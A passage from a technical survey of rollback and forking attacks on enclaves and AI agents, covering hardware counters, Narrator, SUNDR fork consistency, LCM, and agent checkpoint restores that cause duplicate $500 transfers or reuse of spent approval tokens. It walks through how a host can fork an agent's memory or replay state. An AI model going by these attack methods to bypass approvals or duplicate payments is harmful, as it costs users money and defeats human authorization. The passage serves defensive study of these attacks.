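### Slow counters that wear out

Hartono and colleagues collected figures for three kinds of hardware counter. One is part of eMMC, a common type of flash storage with a small replay-protected area.

| Counter | Time to raise it | Time to read it | Expected lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | 80–250 ms | 60–140 ms | 1.05 million increments |
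| TPM | About 25 ms | About 15 ms | 300,000 to 1.4 million |
| eMMC replay-protected area | 20 ms | 4 ms | 4.3 billion |

The SGX counter would wear out in about 29 hours at ten saves a second. The eMMC counter would last more than two and a half years if incremented at its maximum rate.

Published update times for TPMs vary. Niu and colleagues cite 97 milliseconds, while Parno and colleagues measured 30 to 68 milliseconds on three chips. Two of those chips also allowed only one increment every 3.6 or 4.1 seconds. Niu and colleagues report that Intel has dropped support for the SGX counter, so it is no longer an option on current hardware.

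A hardware counter is also part of one machine. If that machine breaks, its owner may still have the sealed file but has lost both the counter and the processor needed to decrypt it.

CRISP, by Hartono and colleagues, is meant to let ordinary software such as databases work with a slow counter. It confirms each write to the program immediately but raises the counter only once for a whole batch of writes. Until the counter is raised, an attacker can roll back writes that were already confirmed. Hartono and colleagues put this window at up to 40 milliseconds for an eMMC counter, twice the time of one increment. In their disk test with a single-threaded program, however, an average batch contained 206 flushes to disk and took 63 milliseconds to become protected.

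A program can avoid the danger by calling a function that waits until the counter has caught up. The refund agent, for example, would save the new count, wait, and only then pay the refund. An attacker could still roll back an unprotected save, but nobody would have acted on it yet, so the rollback would have the same effect as an ordinary crash.

In the same single-threaded test, making the program wait after 1% of its flushes reduced its speed to 31% of what it had been without waiting. Programs with many threads slow down much less, because other threads can keep running while one waits. With batching and some tuning, the database MariaDB reached 83% of its normal speed in a standard benchmark. Hartono and colleagues simulated the eMMC counter in these experiments.

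CRISP doesn't solve the crash problem. It saves state first and then requires an exact match, so a crash at the wrong moment leaves the program unable to start until someone sets up a fresh environment. Hartono and colleagues recommend running extra copies of the service to compensate.

### Counters kept by a group of machines

Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) argued in *ROTE* that a single machine can't prevent rollback efficiently but that several can help one another. In ROTE, enclaves on different machines keep each other's counters in memory, and the counters don't wear out. An update takes one to three milliseconds with four servers, according to figures collected by Hartono and colleagues. Matetic and colleagues concluded that an attacker could break the protection only by resetting every participating machine to its initial state.

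Niu and colleagues later found an easier way to attack ROTE. A flaw in the procedure for restarting a machine let an attacker create two ROTE groups that ran in parallel, each with its own record of the latest state. The researchers also objected that ROTE relies on a trusted administrator to set up the group, which is a problem if the administrator works for the cloud company that the enclave is supposed to guard against. Their other objection was that ROTE raises the counter before saving, so a crash between the two steps can still lock out an honest user.

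Their own system, Narrator, stores a hash of each program's state and next request, as Memoir does, instead of a counter value. It runs on 2*f* + 1 machines, up to *f* of which may be down at any time. Before running a request, a program writes its state and the request to disk and sends the hash to a Narrator enclave on the same machine. That enclave passes the hash to the others and waits for a majority to confirm it, in two rounds of messages. The program then runs the request and releases the result. After a restart, the program asks for the latest hash, and the answer again needs a majority. As in Signal's system, any two majorities share at least one machine. But Narrator doesn't need a full agreement protocol like Raft, because each program orders its own requests without having to agree with other programs on the order.

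Niu and colleagues replaced the trusted administrator with a blockchain, a public log maintained by many parties. During setup, each Narrator enclave records an identifier unique to its machine. If the cloud company tries to start a second group on the same machines, the new enclaves find or conflict with the earlier records and stop. Programs use the blockchain only during setup, because recording every update there would be slow and expensive. An enclave that crashes during this step can never finish setup, because nobody could distinguish the crash from an attempt to create a second group.

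With five Narrator enclaves on a local network, the system handled about 6,000 updates a second, and each took between three and eight milliseconds. Niu and colleagues calculate that this is 30 times as many updates as ROTE and 70 times as many as a TPM counter. Updates were slower when the tests simulated greater distance between enclaves, taking more than 40 milliseconds with a round-trip delay of 20 milliseconds. The tests used four desktop computers, some of which ran more than one enclave, and did not include the blockchain.

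Narrator's security depends on nobody being able to read or alter an enclave's memory, fewer than a third of the blockchain's committee members being dishonest, and the enclaves of a group running on different machines. Its availability depends on a majority of those enclaves staying up, because a restarted enclave needs the help of a working majority to rejoin. If a power cut stops three machines out of five, none of the three can return. An honest customer is then locked out, much as with a single counter, although this takes three failures at once instead of one.

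*Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues, 2023) reports several thousand requests a second for a rollback-protection service that uses Azure Table, a Microsoft cloud database. Each request took 30 milliseconds. This is slower than Narrator on a local network, but the test conditions were so different that the figures are weak evidence of which design is better.

All of these systems check freshness on the server. Clients can also detect a rollback or fork themselves by tracking what the server has shown them, as Brandenburger, Cachin and colleagues proposed in *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017).

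### Updating an enclave or moving it to another machine

Sealing ties a file to one processor and often to one exact version of a program. When the owner wants to replace the machine or fix a bug, the state has to move to a new enclave, and an attacker may try to keep the old enclave running alongside the new one.

*On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (Wilde, Briongos and colleagues, 2026) presents Keyfort, a design for cars and other connected devices that deals with rollback in the device's firmware. RISC-V is an open processor design, and its trusted execution environments (TEEs) rely on a small piece of trusted firmware called the security monitor. Wilde and colleagues give the example of a car with paid features, whose owner has physical access to the car and a motive to reset the enclave that tracks which features they have paid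 for.

Keyfort adds three features to the monitor. It records the latest version of each program and refuses to start an older one, which might contain a known vulnerability. It limits how many copies of a program can run at once, normally to one, so the host can't fork a running enclave by starting another copy. It also provides monotonic counters that an enclave can include in its sealed state. Each counter belongs to the program rather than to one version of it, so an update doesn't reset the counter.

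To move an enclave, the monitor on the new device first creates an inactive copy. The old enclave then encrypts its state with a key made for this one transfer and stops accepting requests. The new enclave loads the state but stays idle until the old monitor has destroyed the original. If the transfer fails before then, the old enclave resumes. Each new attempt uses a new key, so an attacker can't later substitute the state from the failed one. If a message is lost at the end, neither enclave may be running, in which case the old monitor alerts the owner. Wilde and colleagues considered destroying the original later, which would make recovery automatic, but decided against it because both enclaves might then run at the same time for a while.

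On a small test computer, including a counter value made saving or loading a 16-byte state 0.9% to 1.6% slower, with a negligible difference for a one-megabyte state. Moving an enclave with up to 16 kilobytes of state interrupted its service for less than 0.7 seconds, and updating it interrupted service for about 10 milliseconds. With one megabyte of state, the move took 4.5 seconds and interrupted service for 3.7 seconds, so the method suits small records such as subscriptions better than an agent's entire working memory.

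Keyfort's monitor is itself a program that restarts, and Wilde and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could roll it back too unless it keeps the counters in rollback-resistant storage. Many vehicles have such storage in the replay-protected area of a flash chip. But according to Hartono and colleagues, a write to that area takes about 20 milliseconds, so a device that stored every increment there would be as slow as one using a hardware counter.

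TALOS, a system by Vasileaidis and colleagues, moves running enclaves between machines with different TEEs and requires the new machine to prove that it restored the program correctly. A central service first checks and certifies each machine, but takes no part in the transfers. When a machine requests an enclave, the old machine suspends it and sends its encrypted state with a nonce. The new machine loads the state, starts the program, and records the program's memory layout and system calls. It then sends back a hash of these observations and the nonce. The old machine shuts down the original only if the hash matches the expected value.

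The nonce prevents an attacker from passing off the proof from an earlier transfer as a new one, and each machine keeps a register of active enclaves so that it won't start the same one twice. Neither measure ensures that the state stays fresh after the move. Vasileaidis and colleagues call the secure transfer of hardware counters "non-trivial", and TALOS transfers the counter's value as part of the program's state. The new machine then seals that state to its own disk. If the host later restarts the enclave from an older sealed file, the transfer nonce can't be used to detect the rollback, so the new machine needs a working counter of its own.

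### Physical attacks on the hardware

Nearly all of this protection depends on the assumption that an attacker can't get inside the enclave. Parno and colleagues excluded attackers who physically read a computer's memory, and Hartono and colleagues excluded those who inspect a running processor. In 2025, researchers published physical attacks on commercial TEEs that make this assumption much harder to defend when an attacker has direct access to the server.

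An attacker who extracts the key that seals an enclave's state can get past the counter without an old copy. They can write a new state with any refund count they like, and the enclave will accept it because it carries the current counter value.

A stolen attestation key allows an attacker to present an ordinary program as a genuine enclave. In a system such as Narrator, enclaves use attestation to recognise one another when they set up a group. An attacker who got enough false members into the group could have them confirm an outdated state.

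An attacker who can roll back only part of an enclave's memory has less power. Signal's protocol allows for such partial rollbacks on up to two machines at once, whereas Narrator assumes they can't happen. Spreading the enclaves over several sites run by different companies would make a physical attack harder, since the attacker would need access to more than one building.

That is little help when the attacker owns the device. Wilde and colleagues include a car owner with physical control of the vehicle among the attackers Keyfort should resist, but they assume that the owner can't compromise the hardware. The security of the count of paid features therefore depends on the chip that holds the keys.

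## Servers that show different histories to different clients

The defences in the previous section try to stop a host from using old state, with a counter or a group of machines that record the latest version. Another approach gives clients, the people and programs that use the data, a way to detect old data without preventing the host from serving it. This approach predates Intel's SGX enclaves by more than a decade. In *Building secure file systems out of Byzantine storage*, Mazières and Shasha (2002) designed a protocol for SUNDR, a shared file system whose users don't have to trust the server. Li, Krohn and colleagues (2004) built a working version in *Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)*.

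Li and colleagues were thinking mainly of source code. The website SourceForge hosted more than 20,000 software packages at the time, so an intruder could have inserted flaws into programs that ran on thousands or millions of machines. In 2003 an attacker had broken into the main servers of Debian, a version of Linux, and its administrators froze development for several days while they looked for damage. SUNDR's users sign what they write, so an intruder on the server can't forge a change but can still withhold one, such as a security fix. The files that other users then see are all genuine.

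### Linearizability

An honest server should behave as if it handled one request at a time, even when several clients use it at once. Herlihy and Wing, in *Linearizability* (1990), defined this property precisely. A history of requests and answers is linearizable if there is some way to arrange the operations in a single sequence so that:

- an operation that finished before another began also comes before it in the sequence, and
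- every answer is the one the system would have given if it had handled the operations one by one in that order.

Suppose a manager lowers the daily refund limit from five to three. An agent that starts reading the limit after the change is complete must get three. If the read overlaps with the change, either number is acceptable. But once one client has read three, no client that starts reading afterwards may get five.

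A rollback breaks this rule. If the manager lowers the limit and goes home, a dishonest server can restore the earlier copy and give the agent the old limit of five. *Efficient Fork-Linearizable Access to Untrusted Shared Memory* (Cachin, shelat and Shraer, 2007) explains that no protocol can detect this rollback while the two clients communicate only through the server. The agent receives exactly the messages it would have if the manager had never changed the limit.

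### Fork consistency in SUNDR

Mazières and Shasha therefore settled for a weaker guarantee, which they called fork consistency. If the server hides even one change by one client from another, those two clients can never again see each other's changes without detecting the fraud. Mazières, Li and Shasha's talk slides, *Building Secure File Systems out of Byzantine Storage*, describe the aim as magnifying subtle failures into ones that are easy to detect. Two colleagues might not notice one missing edit, but they will probably notice if they stop seeing each other's edits altogether.

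Later papers usually call the property fork-linearizability. In the definition that Cachin and colleagues use, each client *i* has a sequence of operations π*ᵢ* that includes every operation it has completed. Each sequence must be linearizable, and if an operation appears in both π*ᵢ* and π*ⱼ*, everything before it must be the same in both. The sequences therefore form a tree whose branches never rejoin after a fork.

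In the simplest version of SUNDR, the server keeps a list of every operation, including reads. Before each operation, a client downloads the list, checks the signatures and confirms that its own last operation is there. It then adds the new operation and signs the whole list. This would be far too slow, so the real system uses version numbers. Each client has a number that goes up with every operation it performs. For each operation, the client signs a hash of its files together with its own new number and the latest number it has seen from every other client.

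One signed set of numbers is at least as recent as another if none of its numbers is lower than the corresponding number in the other. If the server is honest, any two sets can be ranked this way. The table shows three operations by a manager and an agent on a file of approved vendors. The brackets contain the manager's number, then the agent's.

| Operation | Signed with an honest server | Signed when the server hides the withdrawal |
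|---|---|---|
| The manager approves a vendor | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| The manager withdraws the approval | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| The agent reads the file | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |

In the honest case, (2, 1) is at least as recent as (2, 0). In the dishonest case, (2, 0) has the higher number for the manager and (1, 1) has the higher number for the agent, so neither is at least as recent as the other. The server can't repair this. The manager's next signed set will be (3, 0), and if the server passes it on, the agent will find its own read missing. If the server shows the manager the agent's next set, (1, 2), the manager will find the withdrawal missing. To avoid discovery, the server must permanently stop passing signed sets between the manager and the agent.

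SUNDR also detects when a server rolls back a client's own work, because Li and colleagues assume that every user knows the version number of their last operation. A manager can keep that number on a laptop, but an agent that runs on the host's machine may have nowhere safe to keep it, since restoring the machine to an earlier state would also restore the old number.

### What one message adds

The manager and the agent can discover the fork with a single message that doesn't depend on the server. If the manager sends the agent the signed set (2, 0), the agent compares it with its own (1, 1) and finds that neither is at least as recent as the other. A client that is only behind doesn't set off a false alarm. If the server had been honest and the manager had made another change after the agent's read, the manager's set would be (3, 1), which is at least as recent as the agent's (2, 1).

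If a comparison finds no discrepancy, both clients had the same history up to the older of the two sets, but the server could fork them a moment later. To limit how long a fork can go unnoticed, Li and colleagues suggested a "time stamp box", a small trusted machine that updates one file every five seconds. Clients that can see its latest update know that any fork between them happened within the past five seconds. Clients that are online at the same time can also exchange their latest versions directly, and can stop work whenever they lose contact with each other.

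Li and colleagues found that SUNDR's speed was comparable to that of NFS, a widely used network file system, with some tasks faster and others slower. But the 2002 protocol would have scaled badly. Cachin and colleagues calculated that with 10,000 users it would send about 380 megabytes per operation, compared with 40 kilobytes for their own protocol, though theirs gives less protection against users who collude with the server.

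They also proved that every protocol of this kind must sometimes make a reader wait for another client's unfinished write, even when the server is honest. If the writer crashes during that write, the reader waits indefinitely. Some later systems avoid the wait by answering immediately and telling the client afterwards which of its operations other clients have seen.

### Lightweight Collective Memory

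Brandenburger and colleagues combined the two approaches in Lightweight Collective Memory (LCM). An enclave on the server carries out the requests, so clients don't have to check the results themselves as they do in SUNDR. The enclave has no counter and can't detect whether the host has restarted it from old state, so the clients keep the evidence needed to detect a rollback.

Each client stores the sequence number of its last operation and the value of a hash chain that covers every operation up to that point. It also stores the highest sequence number that it knows a majority of clients have reached. The enclave, for its part, keeps a list of the last number and hash it gave to each client. A request then works as follows:

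1. The client sends the request, encrypted, with its last sequence number and hash.
2. The enclave compares them with its entry for that client. If they differ, it stops.
3. The enclave carries out operation *o* for client *i*, raises the sequence number to *t* and extends the chain: *h*ₜ = Hash(*h*ₜ₋₁ ‖ *o* ‖ *t* ‖ *i*).
4. It encrypts its new state for the host to store, and sends the client the result, the new number and hash, the client's previous hash and the latest majority number.
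5. The client checks that the previous hash matches its own, then stores the new values.

Suppose five clients issue refunds through such an enclave. Client A's refund is operation 7, and the host then restarts the enclave from the state saved after operation 6. When A makes its next request, it sends the number 7 and the matching hash. The enclave's entry for A is older, so the enclave stops. But if client B last acted at operation 5, B passes the check, and B's next refund also becomes operation 7, with a different hash from A's. The host has now forked A and B. If it connects either of them to the other's copy of the enclave, the check will fail.

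B can still get a hint that something is wrong. LCM calls an operation stable with respect to another client once that client has completed a later operation in the same history. The operation is stable among a majority once this holds for more than half of all clients, counting the one that requested it. The enclave determines this from the requests it receives, because a client that sends back an operation's number has evidently received the reply that contained it. If five clients have confirmed operations 12, 11, 9, 6 and 2, three of them have reached operation 9, so everything up to 9 is stable among a majority.

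When a host splits the five clients into groups of three and two, the smaller group's new operations never become stable among a majority. In a split of two, two and one, no group's new operations do. Brandenburger and colleagues note that the majority-stable operations alone always form a linearizable history. A client learns whether an operation is stable only when it makes a request, so a waiting client may have to send dummy requests. An operation may also stay unstable just because the other clients are idle.

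LCM handles ordinary crashes through retries. A client that receives no reply resends the request, marked as a retry. If the enclave saved the result before the crash, it returns that result instead of carrying out the request again. LCM can also move to another machine without transferring a hardware counter.

### The cost compared with a hardware counter

Brandenburger and colleagues tested LCM with a simple database in an SGX enclave on a desktop computer, with up to 32 simulated clients. With LCM, the database handled 67% to 95% as many requests per second as it did without rollback protection, or 72% to 98% when it processed requests in batches. The enclave slowed the database more than LCM did, reducing it to between 42% and 78% of its normal speed.

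They then gave the unprotected version a simulated hardware counter, which added a delay of 60 milliseconds to each operation. That version completed about 12 operations a second, however many clients there were. LCM with batches was 96 to 2,063 times as fast.

The higher figure is somewhat favorable to LCM because the database in that test didn't wait for its data to reach the disk, which it must do to survive a crash. When it did wait, LCM ran at 69% of the unprotected database's speed without batches and at 71% to 75% with them. The simulated counter also went up at every operation. CRISP raises its counter once per batch, and ROTE keeps counters in the memory of other machines, so either should come much closer to LCM's speed. A counter also has the advantage of revealing a rollback immediately, regardless of which client makes the next request.

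### Detection after the fact

Clients can detect a fork only after it has happened. In the refund example, two copies of the agent can pay nine refunds before anyone compares their histories, and detecting the fork doesn't recover the money. Li and colleagues wrote that SUNDR "only detects attacks; it does not resolve them". They noted that programmers could combine diverged files with their existing merging tools, but payments that have already been made can't be merged this way.

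LCM's stability numbers allow a more cautious approach, in which every client records a refund first and pays it only when the record is stable among a majority. A host that forks the clients can then obtain refunds from at most one group, because only one group can contain a majority. But with five clients, a refund has to wait until at least two others have been active, which could take all night.

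*Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) describes a training system in which clients check the enclave's state before the system combines their contributions. If the state is forked or outdated, the system cannot combine the contributions, so the clients detect the problem before it does harm. Other clients usually have no such chance to stop an agent's payment, because it does not need their cooperation.

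Detection also requires clients to return. If a client makes one change and never reconnects, and the others don't know it was online, the server can discard the change without being caught. According to Li and colleagues, this is the only undetectable attack on the integrity or consistency of files that fork consistency leaves open. Owners of agents commonly create this opportunity when they withdraw a permission and then close the laptop, unless the agent also learns of the withdrawal another way.

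*The Forking Way* (Wilde, Gruel and colleagues, 2024) raises further objections to relying on a fixed group of clients, with LCM among its examples. The clients have to be online and trust one another, and adding or removing a member means renegotiating the group's keys. Brandenburger and colleagues considered membership changes easy because an administrator can hand out a new key, but a group whose members change every hour would need that administrator constantly. *The Forking Way* also points out that comparing histories doesn't stop a host from running several copies of a program with random outputs and passing on the result it prefers. This limitation applies to agents too, because language models usually generate text partly at random.

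### Forked agent memory in TEEs

Running an agent in a trusted execution environment doesn't remove the problem, because an agent can pass attestation with stale state. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of protected hardware for agents, lists several things that depend on state continuity, including delegated tasks, audit logs and results passed between agents.

Allen and colleagues describe how the operator of a TEE could fork an agent's memory by restoring an earlier checkpoint and giving the agent different inputs from the first time. The memory then develops into a second version that is inconsistent with the first. They present this as a risk and report no experiment with it. Forks and rollbacks have known countermeasures, but they regard malicious text in a source that the agent trusts as a separate problem, a grand challenge for machine learning that cryptography can't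 solve.

They describe the kind of protection used in ROTE and Narrator, so a restored agent would need enclaves on other machines to confirm that its memory is current. Jin and colleagues likewise use a replicated ledger for agent memory in ElephantAgent. Unlike a comparison between clients, this kind of protection can stop an agent with old memory before it acts.

Allen and colleagues add that such systems can be extended with public blockchains, but cite *The Forking Way* as evidence that developers often do this incorrectly. The paper examines 29 designs that combine blockchains with TEEs and reports new forking attacks on three production-ready platforms, Ten, Phala and the Secret Network, whose developers were notified. On Phala, an operator could run two copies of the same program and choose which one answered a client, so the client might receive an outdated answer. One reason is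 that protection against restoring old state doesn't necessarily prevent someone from starting a second copy.

Blockchains can also fork. Bitcoin and Ethereum sometimes have two competing blocks at the same position until the network settles on one. Wilde, Gruel and colleagues note that a fork could let an operator start two Narrator enclaves on one machine, which Narrator's setup is meant to prevent. They recommend that each enclave include the position and hash of its latest block in its answers, so that clients can recognise an answer from the wrong branch. Blockchains are also slow. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds and Bitcoin about every ten minutes, so an agent that recorded each memory update on either chain would spend much of its time waiting.

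Other researchers have begun to apply client-side comparison to AI systems. *Right to History* (2026) presents a tamper-evident log of an agent's actions and considers an attacker who shows different versions of it to different auditors. A full defence requires the auditors to compare the log's root hash outside the host. *VCT* (2026) applies SUNDR's principle to conversations with language models by having a user's devices exchange signed summaries of what the server has shown them. Unlike in file systems, users often branch a conversation on purpose, so the devices must distinguish those branches from forks made by the server.

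Researchers haven't yet agreed on what a correct history would be for memory that several agents share. *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (2026) notes that nobody has formally defined consistency for this kind of memory and that no framework exists for detecting violations. Linearizability works well for a refund count, where each operation has one right answer. But agents also store plans and evidence, which can contradict each other even if the server has delivered every update in the right order.

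## Agents that pay twice or reuse a spent approval after a restore

Restoring a program to an earlier state doesn't take back anything the program has already sent. Computer scientists call this the output commit problem. Zheng and colleagues apply it to AI agents in *ACRFence* and cite work on it from 1985. Suppose a cash machine pays out $100, crashes before it can record the payment, and restarts from a copy of its records made just before the payment. The restored records don't show that the customer already has the money.

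Saving "paid" before paying doesn't solve this, because a crash between the two steps would leave the customer unpaid. Enclaves have the same problem because saving a copy of their state and updating its counter are also separate steps. Payment services therefore usually rely on the system that receives a request to recognise a repeat.

### How idempotency keys work

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees is idempotent, but turning it up by one degree isn't. An idempotency key gives a payment this property. The client chooses an identifier, often a long random one called a UUID, and sends it with the request. The server makes the payment and stores the key with the result. If the reply gets lost and the client sends the request again with the same key, the server returns the stored result instead of paying again.

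This works only if the server keeps a record of the keys and the client sends the same key each time. Some servers keep no such record. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) examines a protocol that programs use to pay for access to web services. One payment can buy several responses, at the seller's expense, if neither the seller's server nor the service that checks its payments keeps a record of past payments. This often happens without an attacker, because software libraries and load balancers resend requests automatically.

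*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found a gap in ACP, a protocol for purchases by agents. ACP's ordinary web interface requires an idempotency key for every operation that changes a checkout. Its interface for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, has a field for the key but doesn't require it, so a request to complete a purchase can be valid without one. In a draft for another protocol, MPP, the server adds a charge to its running total before it replies. If the reply gets lost, a retry without a stable key can add the charge again. The paper showed this in a mathematical model of the draft, not by attacking working software.

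### A $500 transfer that becomes $1,000

Even a server with perfect records can't recognise a retry if the client sends a new key. In Zheng and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to transfer $500 to Bob, and the agent generates a UUID as the reference. The agent then asks a service that Bob controls to confirm receipt. The service returns a malformed reply, the agent crashes, and the framework restores the checkpoint from before the transfer.

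| Event | Transfers in the agent's memory | Bob has received |
|---|---|---|
| The framework saves a checkpoint | None | $0 |
| The agent transfers $500 with one reference | One | $500 |
| The agent crashes and the framework restores it | None | $500 |
| The agent transfers $500 with a new reference | One | $1,000 |

The bank checks for duplicates by comparing references, so it misses the second payment, which has a new reference. Each further crash and restore adds another $500 payment. An auditor would have trouble spotting the problem because each transfer has its own reference and looks legitimate by itself.

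Zheng and colleagues attribute these failures to how language models generate text. Existing protections assume that a program will send an identical request when it retries, but a restored model writes the request from scratch. Rounding differences in the graphics processors can change the text even at temperature zero, a setting meant to make a model always choose the most likely next token.

Part of the problem is older than language models, though. An ordinary program would also create a new random key if it restarted from a copy saved before it had chosen one. With a language model, the rest of the request may change too, so the bank can't reliably spot the duplicate by comparing the wording. The agent pays twice because it creates a new random key after a restore, whereas the web servers that Ristenpart and Yilek restored leaked their private keys because they repeated a random number.

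### An approval that deletes the wrong customer's data

The second example involves a single-use token, a piece of data that proves a manager has approved an action. Alice has asked a company to delete her data, as European law allows. An employee gives the job to an agent, which obtains the manager's approval as a token and deletes the data. The server marks the token as used. The employee then restores the agent to its state just after the approval, so its memory again contains the token but no record of the deletion. The employee now tells the agent to delete Bob's data instead.

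A stateless server checks only the token's signature, which is still valid, so it deletes Bob's data. A stateful server also looks the token up in its own list of used tokens, which rewinding the agent doesn't change, so it refuses the request.

The approval in this example is also weak because it doesn't tie the token to Alice. If the manager had signed the words "delete Alice's data", even a stateless server could have refused to delete Bob's. But somebody could still use the token twice on the same target. Repeating a deletion would do little harm, but repeating a payment would do a lot, so a payment approval needs both a named recipient and a record of use.

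Ding and colleagues argue from such cases that a restore is itself a change of state and should never leave an agent with more authority or a wider scope than it had before. They say researchers instead treat rollback as a feature to add.

### Ten restores and two reused tokens

Zheng and colleagues tested both examples with Claude Code and its built-in checkpoints, but ran it on Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They simulated all the outside services, including a bank that recognised duplicates by UUID and an approval service that could check tokens either way. They placed each checkpoint after the agent had verified the request and before it took the irreversible step.

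All ten restores led to a duplicate, while ten runs without a checkpoint produced none. Both attempts to reuse a token succeeded with the stateless approval service, but every attempt failed with the stateful one.

These samples are very small. At 95% confidence, ten out of ten is compatible with a true rate as low as 69%, and two out of two with a true rate as low as 16%. The difference between ten and zero is still far too large to be chance, so the restore clearly caused the duplicates. The token result was predictable without statistics, because a server that checks only signatures will accept a genuine token however many times it arrives.

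The experiment is much weaker evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere, because it covered one model in one agent, and a real bank may look for duplicates by amount and recipient as well as by reference. Zheng and colleagues conclude that agents "inevitably" produce different calls after a restore, but ten trials cannot establish that. They also report no trials in which the checkpoint already contained the UUID. Such trials would have shown whether the agent copies the existing key or makes up a new one.

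### What users and developers have reported

The same paper counts at least 45 issues across 12 agent frameworks. Most are ordinary bugs or documented behaviour. The table sorts the frameworks by the main finding Zheng and colleagues give for each and the title of the report they cite.

| Problem | Frameworks |
|---|---|
| An action runs again after a pause or an approval | LangGraph, Claude Code |
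| Something runs twice, with no mention of a restore | CrewAI, AutoGen, OpenAI Agents, OpenHands, Vercel AI, LiveKit |
| A retried incoming message causes a second charge | n8n |
| A rewind or undo leaves the wrong things changed | Google ADK, Cursor |
| An outsider can resend a genuine message | OpenClaw |

The six frameworks in the second row show that agents often repeat actions, but they are weak evidence about restores. For example, the CrewAI report is about a team of agents that runs twice on every call.

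A LangGraph program consists of steps called nodes, and a node can pause to ask a person for approval. When the person answers, the program restarts the whole node, so anything the node did before the pause happens again. If a node asks several questions in a loop, the first answer repeats one round of the loop, the second repeats two, and so on. LangChain warns developers about this and advises them to put payments and similar actions after the pause or in a separate node. According to an answer on LangChain's forum, in *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, the restart is intentional, and a node has no supported way to find out whether it is running for the first time.

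For companies that keep approvals in a separate system, LangChain also advises that the program treat a person's answer only as a sign that the person has returned, then check the approval system to see whether the job has been approved. This keeps the decision outside the restored state, much like the stateful server's list of used tokens.

ADK is Google's toolkit for building agents. According to ADK's *Rewind sessions for agents*, a rewind restores the state of one session but not data shared across a user's sessions, and developers must restore any outside systems themselves. ADK keeps the cancelled requests in its log but doesn't send them to the model, so a developer could check the log for payments missing from the model's context.

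The report that Zheng and colleagues cite about Vault, HashiCorp's password and token store, documents a bug in widely used software and involves no AI agent. Someone used a single-use token to take a snapshot of Vault's database. According to the report's title, the token reappeared when the database was restored, and nobody could revoke it. The snapshot probably captured the database before Vault had finished using up the token. A HashiCorp forum thread, *How to make a policy for creating raft storage snapshots?*, shows that operators give limited-use tokens to the programs that take snapshots. Zheng and colleagues don't mention anyone exploiting the bug.

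A restored copy of Vault may also try to revoke passwords that the live system still uses for outside services, so HashiCorp tells customers in *Restore a Vault snapshot* to test restores on an isolated network.

Only the OpenClaw report is a security advisory. OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that people can control through chat apps, including Nextcloud Talk. Nextcloud signs each message it forwards, and OpenClaw checked the signature. But according to *GHSA-r9q5-c7qc-p26w* (2026), an entry in the OSV database of software flaws, OpenClaw kept no lasting record of the messages it had handled. An attacker who had captured a genuine message could send it again after a restart, or once a certain time had passed, and the agent would process it a second time.

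Version 2026.2.25 fixed this by storing a permanent record of handled messages and checking it before the agent acts. The advisory rates the flaw 5.3 out of 10 and OSV's *CVE-2026-28449* (2026) rates it 6.3, both medium severity. Neither entry mentions a victim. The flaw involves replaying an incoming message, so it doesn't show that anyone has attacked an agent by restoring a checkpoint.

### The replay-or-fork rule

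Zheng and colleagues propose a program called ACRFence that would sit between the agent and its tools. It would log every irreversible action with its details and the branch of the agent's history that it belongs to. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new request with the log and choose one of three responses:

- If the new request means the same as an old one, ACRFence returns the old result and doesn't repeat the action.
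- If the request differs in something that matters, such as the recipient, ACRFence blocks it and shows the earlier entry. The agent can continue only on an explicitly declared new branch.
- If the request would reuse a spent token, ACRFence tells the agent so before it tries.

In the $500 example, the comparison would ignore the new UUID and match the two requests by amount and recipient. The agent would receive the original receipt, and Bob would not be paid again. Because a model makes the comparison, developers don't have to specify which details matter for every tool.

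The researchers haven't built ACRFence. They acknowledge that the judging model could misclassify a request or be deceived by an attacker, and they haven't measured its accuracy or overhead. If the model mistakes a new payment for a repeat, the agent gets an old receipt and a supplier goes unpaid. If it mistakes a repeat for a new payment, somebody may approve a new branch and pay twice. Two bills from one supplier may differ only in their invoice number, so the model has to notice that difference, but it has to ignore a new request number, which may be all that changes when the agent retries a payment.

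The third response is also weaker than a stateful server. Telling an agent that a token is spent can prevent accidental reuse, but a server that keeps a list of used tokens would refuse the request whatever the agent does.

### Keys chosen outside the model

A simpler remedy is to let ordinary code choose the idempotency key. The code could save a random key in the checkpoint before the agent pays, so a restored agent would send the same key. This fails if somebody restores a checkpoint from before the code chose the key. Wu and colleagues obtained two payments under one approval in LangGraph because the repeated request had no stable key.

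The code could instead derive the key from the task, for example from an order number. Every restored or forked copy would then produce the same key without having to store it. But a shop could then make only one refund per order, unless the key also included something to distinguish separate refunds.

Keys like these would have stopped Bob's second $500, but they wouldn't enforce a total. In the shop example with a limit of five refunds a day, the nine refunds can go to nine customers under nine different keys, so the payment service would have no reason to reject any of them.

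### Durable execution

Durable execution lets long programs survive crashes. The system records each completed step in a journal. After a crash, it runs the program again from the start but takes the results of completed steps from the journal. Vanlightly (2025) explains that the code deciding which step comes next must therefore be deterministic, and that the steps themselves must be idempotent or able to tolerate duplicates. According to AWS's *Determinism during replay*, anything a developer leaves outside a recorded step runs again on every replay. LangChain's *Durable execution* describes a similar feature in LangGraph, where developers can wrap an action in a "task" and the program reuses its stored result when it resumes.

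Zheng and colleagues object that such systems assume a deterministic program, which a language model is not. That objection is much weaker if the journal also includes the model's replies. Google's documentation describes an add-on for ADK from the company Restate that records every model and tool call. If the model has already written a transfer request with its UUID, a restarted agent gets the same request from the journal, and the bank can recognise the repeat.

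The bank's help is still necessary, because the system may crash after making a payment but before recording it. AWS lets developers choose what happens next. By default a step runs at least once, so an interrupted step runs again. For charging a card or sending a text message, AWS recommends running the step at most once, and a developer who wants a strict limit of one attempt must also turn off retries. Then nobody may know whether an interrupted payment went through, and someone has to check.

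A journal protects better against crashes than against deliberate rewinds. Restate's add-on also lets a developer restart an agent from any earlier step. If the model then generates its next request from scratch, that request may again contain a new UUID.

### Atomix and Cordon

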